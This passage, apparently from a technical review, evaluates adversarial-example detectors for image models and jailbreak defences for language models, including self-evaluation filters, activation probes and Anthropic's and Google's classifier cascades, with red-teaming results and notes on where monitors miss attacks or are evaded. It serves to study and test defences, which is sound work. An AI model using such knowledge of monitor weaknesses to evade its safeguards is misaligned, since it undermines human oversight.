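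Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect an error if one or two bits flip, but can correct it by majority vote only if one bit flips.

### From a classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier's answer changes anywhere within ε/2 of it. If this detector accepted an attacked image with a wrong label, the classifier would give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the attacked image, including the midpoint between it and the clean image. That midpoint is also within ε/2 of the clean image, so the classifier would not be robust at ε/2, which contradicts the assumption.

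In the one-number example, a classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" at 12.5, and the detector rejects inputs from 10.5 to 14.5. An attacker who starts at 10 therefore has to move by more than 4 to get "dog" accepted. But the detector also rejects a clean cat at 11, which the classifier labelled correctly. In general, the detector's accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

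In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built a practical version that uses PGD to search for a nearby change of class. They kept the search radius small, at 0.0055 (about 1.4/255), so that the system rejected only about 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise have classified correctly. The smaller radius weakens the guarantee, because at a budget of 8/255 the system's robustness depends on the classifier's robustness at about 6.6/255 instead of 4/255. Under attacks designed for the system, it was robust on 57.1% of images. A similarly trained classifier that rejected low-confidence inputs reached 50.0%.

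Chen and colleagues also criticize Tramèr's way of counting errors because it never counts rejecting an altered image as an error, however small the change. One earlier system, CCAT, scored 75.5% on MNIST against changes of up to 0.4 and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some version altered by no more than 0.02, so an attacker could easily stop it from answering.

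### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem does not rule out robust detection or an advantage for detectors. Resisting changes of 4/255 is considerably easier than resisting changes of 8/255, so the option to reject can raise robust accuracy at a given budget.

The hardness result also applies only to worst-case robustness, so it does not limit how well SelfChecker++ or any other detector can catch attacks not designed to evade it.

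Computing time is a more serious limitation. For a neural network, the search in step 2 is an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably, so a fast robust detector could exist even if every robust classifier were slow. Tramèr answers that a slow but highly robust classifier would still be a surprise, because no known method gains much robustness from extra computing time. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. Its much lower accuracy on new images suggests that it lacks data, which the construction does not add.

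Later theory shows that extra computation can help in some settings. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed a task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. The result relies on cryptographic assumptions and on a generative task, where one input can have many valid answers. For image classifiers, Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation in which no defence that did extra work on each input improved on a fixed model under adaptive attack.

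Tramèr's proof also requires each input to have a single right answer. If inputs can have many valid answers, an answer accepted for a nearby input may be wrong for the original. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification, under their definitions. For a generative task they constructed, answering correctly was possible but detection was not.

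The theorem has two further conditions. First, the measure of a change's size must obey the triangle inequality. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not. Second, the defender must fix the model before the attack. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the defender adjust the model to the unlabelled test images, including the attacked ones, and reject those near a class boundary. It reports 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier it cites.

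### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy in his sense, so he estimated it from their error rates:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images).

This is a cautious estimate, because it counts twice any image that causes two kinds of error. He then compared each result with the best classifier he knew of at half the budget. The table shows four detectors that appeared earlier among the methods or the attacks.

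| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Change in logits under noise | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

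For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The margin was under 10 percentage points for three and at least 11 for the other nine. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough in classification.

The most extreme case was a 2021 detector whose designers did test it against adaptive attacks. On MNIST, it reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks that could change an image by an L2 distance of up to 8.9, at a false-positive rate of up to 20%. But 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could usually submit a real image of another digit, which the detector should not flag. The test attack must have missed this option.

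Most of the other papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their detection rates as estimates of worst-case performance. The reported rates may be correct for those attacks, but his comparison shows that they are very unlikely to hold for every change within the budget.

A detector can also pass the check without being robust. The last detector in the table passed, since 66% is below 79%, but Hosseini and colleagues reduced it to catching 2.2% of attacks.

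The check cannot be applied to SelfChecker++ because Xiao and colleagues do not report the budget for their attacks. For PGD on CIFAR-10, its error rates would give an estimate of about 65%. If the budget were 8/255, SelfChecker++ would pass, but passing would be no stronger evidence of robustness than it was for the noise-based detector.

Certified defences test the theorem better, because their robust accuracy comes from a mathematical proof and not from failed attacks. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier published in 2020 reached 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector published in 2021 reached 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. Tramèr notes that the match between the classifier and detector figures is weaker evidence than it looks, since extra computing time can clearly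 improve certification.

### Checking a recent claim

Yun and colleagues report that their detector, combined with an adversarially trained base model, had a robust accuracy of at least 93.3% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 5%. If correct, this implies a classifier with 93.3% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best figure in Tramèr's review was about 79%, so the claim looks like a 14-point advance.

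However, the 93.3% leaves out the base model's mistakes on clean images and the detector's false rejections. Adjusting for both requires the adversarially trained model's accuracy on clean images, which Yun and colleagues do not give. Their ordinary model, with the same architecture, was 92.5% accurate. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, found that adversarial training at this budget lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 to 7.8 points when the architectures matched. That suggests the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy is between 84.7% and 87.7%.

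| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly before the attack | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| Also no accepted error under attack (93.3% of those) | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| After subtracting 5 points for false rejections | 74.0% | 76.8% |

The last row is again a cautious estimate, because some of the rejected clean images may already have counted as failures. The adjusted result is therefore roughly 74% to 82%, close to the 79% benchmark, so the claim does not imply a breakthrough. The benchmark dates from 2021 and comes from a model trained without extra data, so today's best classifier at 4/255 may well do better.

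It is still a strong claim for a network with only 1.7 million parameters. Fast forms of adversarial training, which trade some robustness for speed, give much lower figures at 4/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 62.1% under AutoAttack, and *SORA* (2026) reports 66.9% under a weaker ten-step PGD attack. If the base model was no more robust than these models, the detector would have to account for much of the result.

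Another test by Yun and colleagues gives some idea of how much the detector helps. Under an adaptive attack, an adversarially trained model classified 55.9% of images correctly, and adding the detector raised accuracy to 83.1%. The higher figure counts a rejected image as a success even if the model had misclassified the clean version. Subtracting all the likely mistakes on clean images, and 5 points for false rejections, would leave 63% to 66%. This lower limit for the test is much easier to reconcile with the results from fast training.

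## Language models that check their own answers and activations

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making weapons. An adversarial input to such a model, often called a jailbreak, is a prompt written to get an answer the model should refuse to give. Self-checking takes two forms. The model, or a copy of it, can judge the answer it has written, or a small classifier called a probe can read the model's activations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed probes for their commercial models, mainly because probes take little computation to run.

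### What changes when the input is text

Text has no agreed perturbation budget. Someone can reword a whole request without changing its meaning, or reverse its meaning by adding "not", so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Testers therefore use collections of known jailbreaks or pay people to find new ones. Tramèr's comparison between detectors and classifiers doesn't apply directly to text, because it needs a measure of distance and a single right answer for each input.

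Success is also harder to judge. A tester can compare an image's predicted class with its label, but a written answer has to be graded for harm, usually by another language model in large tests. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, checked 40 answers that a standard grader had marked as harmful. Only three met their stricter standard, which required harm that a person could act on.

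An alarm replaces the answer with a refusal, so there is no equivalent of advice accuracy. A false alarm means a harmless request is refused, and because attacks are rare in real traffic, most of these refusals can be wrong even at a low false-positive rate.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, proposed a check that needs no training:

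1. The model answers the user's prompt as usual.
2. The system places the answer inside a fixed question asking whether the text is harmful.
3. A second copy of the model, or a different model, reads the question and replies yes or no.
4. If the reply is yes, the system withholds the answer.

The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. When each model judged its own answers, the results depended on whether the question came before or after the text:

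| Model judging itself | Position of the question | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Before the text | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | After the text | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Before the text | 96% | 42% |
| Llama 2 | After the text | 98% | 9% |

When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on the 50 harmless answers, but with so few answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The harmful answers were also easy cases, at least for Llama 2, because the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful ones. The attacks aimed only to make the first model answer, so the claim that the method cuts attack success to "virtually 0" applies to attackers who don't try to fool the filter.

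*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024), a separate study of the same idea, found that when attackers added text to a harmful request, self-evaluation held up better than commercial moderation services and Llama Guard, a model built for moderation. It also acknowledges that self-evaluation can itself be attacked.

The main practical drawback is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a similarly capable model to check every exchange can double the cost of running the system.

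### Reading the activations with a probe

A probe avoids most of this cost by reusing values the model has already computed. Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies these values by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w*·*h*ₜ + *b*),

where *h*ₜ holds the activations at token *t*, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, using text labelled harmful or harmless, and leaves the language model unchanged.

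A probe works much like Kaya's internal classifiers for image networks, but it checks for signs of harm rather than disagreement between layers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a method closer to layer-by-layer checking, which scores a prompt by how the uncertainty of the model's predictions at intermediate layers changes from token to token.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

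Their own probe, developed at Anthropic, scores an answer while the model is still writing it. This makes training harder, because each label covers a whole exchange and a harmful answer may begin with harmless sentences. The researchers first average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token is unlikely to cause an alarm. They then weight the training loss at each position by

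*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score. If a harmful exchange had scores of −4, −3 and 3 at three positions, the last would receive 99.7% of the weight, so training would hardly penalise the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the most suspicious position gets the most weight, which teaches the probe to avoid brief false alarms.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

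Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the January 2026 version, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two scores helps because they were less correlated on jailbreak attempts than the scores of two separate classifiers.

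Used alone, the probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests by human attackers. The researchers had set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Cunningham and colleagues then ran the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, without letting it block anything, and compared it with three earlier designs. The "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with its prompt, and the cascade without a probe uses a smaller language model as its first stage.

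| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused one exchange in 2,000. The false refusal rate may be lower, since some of those exchanges could have been harmful.

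The paper compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025. The paper's own figure for the previous generation is 0.073%, so the reduction from that generation is about a third. The new system refused about 39% more traffic than the cascade without a probe, but used an eighth of the compute.

The evidence that the system with a probe is also more robust is weaker. An attack counted as a "serious failure" if it drew out answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, as judged by a language model. Human attackers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts against this system, compared with five in 569,000 against the cascade without a probe. If the two systems were equally robust, there would be nearly an even chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts.

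People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the complete system, which is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. None found a single method that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the main test programme had found such methods against the cascade without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

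### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. These probes read only the prompt, and long prompts were a particular problem. Suppose a 100,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 20 tokens, each scoring 10, and every other token scores −1. The average is about −1, so a probe that averages the scores misses the request. A probe that uses the highest score detects it, but each additional harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm.

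The selected probe averages token scores within windows of ten tokens, using learned weights that favor informative tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. The table compares it with two simple linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify each input. The "rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another model reworded.

| Checker | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks caught | Long attacks caught | Known jailbreaks caught | Rewritten attacks caught |
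|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 86.3% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 52.4% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 88.6% | 98.3% | 97.1% | 85.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 79.4% |

The selected probe caught as many short attacks as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it flagged more than twice as many ordinary prompts and missed twice as many rewritten attacks. Flash was also a weaker baseline than Anthropic's, because it was given instructions but not trained for this task.

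A cascade that sent only uncertain prompts to Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the cost saving is much clearer than the accuracy gain. Kramár and colleagues also report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The 0.7% false-positive rate of Google's probe is 14 times Anthropic's refusal rate, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Google tested the probe alone, on coding prompts that can resemble requests for cyberattacks, while Anthropic measured a complete cascade on general traffic.

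### Thresholds that fail on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read model activations or gradients, using four open models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. They first set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On real users' harmless prompts, the same thresholds often flagged far more. For a linear probe on Llama 2, the results were:

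| How the threshold was set | Real users' harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of curated prompts | 19.8% | 95.4% |
| 5% of real users' prompts | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| 1% of real users' prompts | 1.2% | 36.3% |

With thresholds set to flag 1% of real users' prompts, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. One detector, which ranks a prompt's nearest harmless and malicious examples at each layer, had an AUC of 0.962 on Llama 3 but caught only 17.4% of attacks. On Llama 2, its detection rate for one attack family rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because those attacks had very similar scores, just below the threshold.

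These results don't contradict Anthropic's, since the linear probe was trained on only 1,600 examples and the models were small and several years old. But they show how much a detection rate can depend on the choice of harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports another test, in which a threshold meant to block 1% of the prompts in one harmless collection blocked 26% of those in another.

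A probe can also score well by learning something irrelevant. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that look for hostile instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. In the standard test, text length and position in the conversation alone gave AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the model's activations. Adding closely matched harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms on conversations without an injection from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model.

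### Detection without examples of attacks

Probes trained on known attacks may miss new kinds. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026), Chen, Kur and colleagues instead model safe responses and flag anything unusual, as the distance-based detectors do for images. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector. In a typical case, about 100 of 16,384 features are nonzero.

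The simpler of their two detectors groups about 165,000 safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps the 25 to 400 features that are active most often. It assigns a new response to the nearest cluster and adds up the absolute differences from that cluster's average over the features it kept. The second detector learns which features to keep for each cluster and measures how poorly they rebuild the original activations. The table gives averages for five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

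| Detector | AUC | Unsafe responses caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 0.904 | 47.2% |
| Rebuilding error, features learned per cluster | 0.909 | 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 47.7% |
| Mixture of Gaussian distributions | 0.903 | 60.7% |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94.3% |

The sparse features brought little improvement over the older mixture model, and the trained probe caught far more when the test attacks resembled its training data. The unsupervised methods also relied partly on labels, because the researchers chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUC, which requires labeled unsafe examples.

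Unfamiliar but harmless text was a larger problem. The simpler detector flagged 12% to 92% of two kinds of harmless text absent from training, depending on the model. Adjusting the scores in each cluster using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones reduced this to at most 4.1%. However, these examples came from the same sources as the test, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a third kind of text.

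Detectors fixed in advance have often failed against prompts adapted to evade them, so Chen and colleagues limit their claim to new unsafe inputs not adapted to the detector. Even that claim may be too broad. In a further test on two models, their simpler detector flagged none of 100 attack attempts, even though the attack targeted only the models' refusals and ignored the detector's score.

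## Baselines, benchmarks and tests for a fair comparison

A fair test compares a self-checking network with simpler systems at the same false-positive rate. It also uses enough inputs to tell the results apart, and attacks strong enough to expose a weak detector. The SelfChecker++ tests meet only some of these conditions, but readers can work out one missing comparison from the published figures.

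### Seven baselines

Each baseline stands for a simpler explanation of a gain in detection or accuracy. Xiao and colleagues ran three of these seven when they tested SelfChecker++ under attack:

| Baseline | What beating it rules out | In the SelfChecker++ attack tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | The system has no benefit, or does harm | Yes |
| Base model's highest softmax probability, with a threshold at the same false-positive rate | The network's own confidence would have worked as well | No |
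| Repair step applied to every input | The gain comes from the repair, and the alarm adds nothing | Yes |
| Random alarms at the same rate | It makes no difference which inputs the alarm picks | No, but the published figures allow an estimate |
| Standard feature-based detector | An established method would have worked as well | Yes (Dissector) |
| Adversarially trained model without a detector | Robust training alone would have given the same protection | No |
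| Second model of equal cost | Any other use of the extra computing time would have worked as well | No |

Using the base model's highest probability requires no extra computation. Although most of VGG-16's mistakes on CIFAR-10 had a top probability above 70%, a tester can set the threshold higher. If 95% of correct predictions had a probability above 98%, a threshold of 98% would have a false-positive rate of 5% and catch every mistake made with 80% or 90% confidence.

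Applying the repair step to every input shows how much of the gain depends on the alarm. By this test, the alarm in SelfChecker++ added little on Fashion-MNIST but was essential on CIFAR-10, where replacing every image lowered accuracy.

Random alarms test whether the alarm picks the right inputs. If random alarms sound on a share *r* of all inputs and the generator replaces those inputs, the expected accuracy is

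base accuracy + *r* · (accuracy with every input replaced − base accuracy).

For the RobOT attack, the published figures give these estimates:

| Dataset | Inputs with an alarm | Base model | Random alarms with repair | SelfChecker++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.1% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 73.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 43.8% | 47.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.3% | 45.4% | 36.6% | 53.3% |

SelfChecker++ beats random alarms by 14 to 18 points on all three datasets. This is good evidence that its alarm selects useful inputs when the attacker doesn't take the alarm into account.

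Dissector is a reasonable feature-based detector to compare against, but Xiao and colleagues chose it over the Mahalanobis detector because of published AUCs. Their own argument about thresholds implies that those AUCs don't show which detector would have been the stronger competitor.

Xiao and colleagues object to adversarial training because no training set can include every possible change to an input, and because it makes training take more computation. Both points are true, but neither shows that SelfChecker++ gives better protection. A detector's measured gain also depends on the baseline, so quoting only the gain on a weak model would exaggerate what the detector adds to a strong one. Yun and colleagues added their detector to three adversarially trained models and attacked the combined systems. Robust accuracy rose by 70.6 points for a model that started at 6.8%, by 61.9 points for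 one at 12.7%, and by 27.2 points for one at 55.9%.

A baseline given the same computing time as SelfChecker could be a large committee of networks or one much larger network. With ResNet-20, ConfidNet, which runs two networks, took 1.36 milliseconds per input. SelfChecker took 42.6 milliseconds, enough time for about 60 passes through a network of that size, though faster code for its density estimates might narrow the gap. It is hard to predict how well either baseline would do, since the three-network vote that Guerriero and colleagues tested missed at least half of the mistakes.

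Vashagh and Razavi-Far's baselines have a similar gap. Their verifier is an adversarially trained classifier, so it could replace the base model instead of checking it. Their comparison leaves out this option, which would need only one network and would reject no inputs.

### The same errors and the same false-positive rate

Two detection rates are comparable only if both studies count the same events as errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions, since an input's familiarity doesn't reliably indicate whether it is safe. It also recommends testing each expected threat separately, because a monitor may handle some much better than others. For adversarial examples, this means reporting results separately for attacks that fool the base model, attacks that fail,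 and the model's ordinary mistakes.

The two detectors must also run at the same false-positive rate. Yun and colleagues tested their combined score, RLT, against FGSM attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In their table, a clean image counts as correct only if the base model classifies it correctly and the detector accepts it. An attacked image counts as correct if the base model classifies it correctly or the detector flags it.

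| False-positive rate | Attacks detected | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 84.6% | 97.3% |

The same detector catches 58% or 95% of attacks, depending on the threshold. If one paper reported its detector's results at a 1% false-positive rate and another reported an identical detector's results at 10%, the second detector would seem far better.

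Reporting results at both 1% and 5% shows how much detection falls as the threshold gets stricter. For the verifier under PGD attacks aimed at it, detection fell from 41.7% at 5% to 24.8% at 1% on SVHN, and from 46.9% to 29.0% on STL-10. The 1% result is more relevant to a system that rarely faces attacks, while the 5% result needs fewer clean images to measure accurately.

When the attack share is unknown, Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that maximises the product of the last two columns. That rule selects 10%, where the product is 82.3%. The product is a valid lower limit on overall accuracy at any attack share, but the smaller of the two columns is a higher lower limit, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The smaller value is 71.4% at the 1% setting, 88.5% at 5% and 84.6% at 10%, so the 5% setting has the highest guaranteed accuracy against this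 attack.

Results at fixed thresholds also help check an AUC. In their main comparison, Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 99.99% for RLT against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In their table of operating points, the detector catches 88.9% of AutoAttack images at 5% false positives and only 93.9% at 50%. A curve through the points in that table cannot have an AUC above about 96.2%, even if detection is perfect at every false-positive rate above 50%. The two results must come from different inputs or different versions of the detector, although both tests used the same type of network and, apparently, the same budget.

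SelfChecker++ bases its final decision on which class scores highest, not on an adjustable threshold, so a tester would have to modify it to match its false-positive rate to another detector's. The tester could use the gap between the highest class score and the predicted class's score as a suspicion score, then choose the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%.

### Setting the threshold on separate clean data

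Designers should set the detection threshold on clean images that they haven't used to build or test the detector. If they set it on the test images, the false-positive rate will match the target by construction. If they set it on the images used to fit the detector, those images may look more normal than new ones, which would make the threshold too low and the real false-positive rate too high.

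Yun and colleagues used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images to train their detector's components and 5,000 more to convert its scores into percentiles. They set the threshold on 5,000 images from the test set and measured the false-positive rate on the other 5,000. The target rate was 5%, and the detector flagged 279 images, or 5.58%. The 95% interval for that rate is 4.98% to 6.25%, which only just includes the target.

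That interval covers chance variation in the 5,000 evaluation images, but the threshold also depends on which images were used to set it. Each source of variation contributes a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, or 0.44 when combined. A gap of at least 0.58 points would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so the result is consistent with a correct 5% threshold. The method's mathematical guarantee applies to the average over many possible calibration sets, so any single threshold can miss the target.

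To show how the error depends on the number of calibration images, Yun and colleagues drew 100 random samples of each size and set a 5% threshold on each:

| Clean images used to set the threshold | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
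| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

With 100 images, about one threshold in 20 produced a false-positive rate above 8.3%. The last row probably makes the variation look too small, because samples of 2,500 from a pool of 5,000 share many images.

Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate requires more data. With 100 calibration images, the method must use the highest score in the set, so a single unusual image determines the threshold. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation of the resulting false-positive rate is about 0.3 points, still almost a third of the target.

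More calibration data doesn't help if later inputs differ from those used for calibration. In one test of Yun and colleagues' detector, pixelation raised the false-positive rate to 78.8% and random noise raised it to 35.0%, while changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness left it between 4.7% and 6.5%. Setting a new threshold for each kind of change brought every rate to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

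Recalibrating the detector could make it miss many attacks, because the threshold has to rise above the scores of nearly all pixelated images to bring their false-alarm rate back to about 5%. The results for changed images don't include detection rates, so a tester should measure both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate again after recalibrating.

### Sampling error

On MNIST with ConvNet, SelfChecker detected 40 (62.50%) of the 64 mistakes that the network made on 10,000 images, and Dissector detected 39 (60.94%). The 95% intervals for these rates are about 50% to 73% for SelfChecker and 49% to 72% for Dissector.

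Both detectors were tested on the same 64 mistakes, so a more precise comparison looks at the mistakes that only one of them caught. If the detectors were equally good, either would be equally likely to have caught each of these. Even if Dissector caught nothing that SelfChecker missed, SelfChecker would have to catch six mistakes that Dissector missed before the difference passed the usual 5% significance test. Six of 64 is 9.4%, so a smaller lead on this test cannot be distinguished from chance.

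Confirming a real difference of 1.56 points would take a much larger test. With separate test images for each detector, the test would need about 15,000 mistakes per detector to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. ConvNet would have to classify some 2.4 million digits to make that many. Using the same images for both detectors would reduce the number of digits needed, but not to anywhere near 10,000.

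The results on adversarial inputs are based on larger counts. The published rates suggest that the RobOT test on MNIST contained 4,000 inputs. If so, SelfChecker++ caught 1,107 of 1,981 wrong predictions, and its detection rate of 55.9% has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 58%. Dissector's rate was 5.8%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Measured false-positive rates are also uncertain. Ten false alarms on 1,000 clean images give a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The expected number of false alarms in real use could therefore be half the estimate or nearly double it.

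These intervals describe chance variation in the test images, but retraining the same system can change the result more. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier three times on CIFAR-10 and attacked each version with PGD. Detection at a 5% false-positive rate averaged 38.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points across versions. Repeatedly drawing different sets of 1,000 attacked images would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. A paper that trains its detector once and bases its interval on the number of images can therefore make the result look much more certain than it is.

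### Testing the attack

A failed attack may mean that the system is robust or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test that separates the two by planting adversarial examples for the attack to find. For a classifier without a detector, it works as follows:

1. Take a clean image and draw random altered versions of it. Some lie well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one lies exactly at its limit.
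2. Keep all of the network's layers except the last. Train a new last layer to label the clean image and the inner versions 0, and the versions at the limit 1.
3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. Every version at the limit is now an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and has a different label from the clean image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds an input labelled 1.

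The score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95 because a good attack should nearly always find an example that is known to exist.

A system with a detector needs two versions of the test. The regular test plants examples that the detector accepts, so the attack must change the label without causing an alarm. But the detector was built for a different task and may rarely flag inputs in this one, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted test therefore plants examples that the detector flags, so the attack must change the label and cause an alarm. An attack that passes both tests is probably taking the detector into account.

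Zimmermann and colleagues applied these tests to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One of the defences was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its original evaluation used an attack that targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann's team wrote a new attack that also imitated the features of a normal image. It scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

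Another defence reportedly had a robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its evaluation scored only 0.04. The code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the evaluation scored 1.0 and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

Passing the test does not prove that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the network's predicted label rather than the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot expose this error, because its modified network classifies every clean image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each attack with a random search that makes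 about as many attempts.

An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence. This happened with the improved attacks on four of the 13 defences, probably because even stronger attacks exist. Failing the test means that a stronger attack might succeed more often, which casts doubt on a claim of robustness but not on a demonstrated break.

The test would need to be adapted somewhat for SelfChecker++, because its alarm compares the layers with one of the base model's original classes, while the modified network outputs only 0 or 1. A tester could keep the original last layer for the alarm and use the new one only to judge whether the attack had changed the label.

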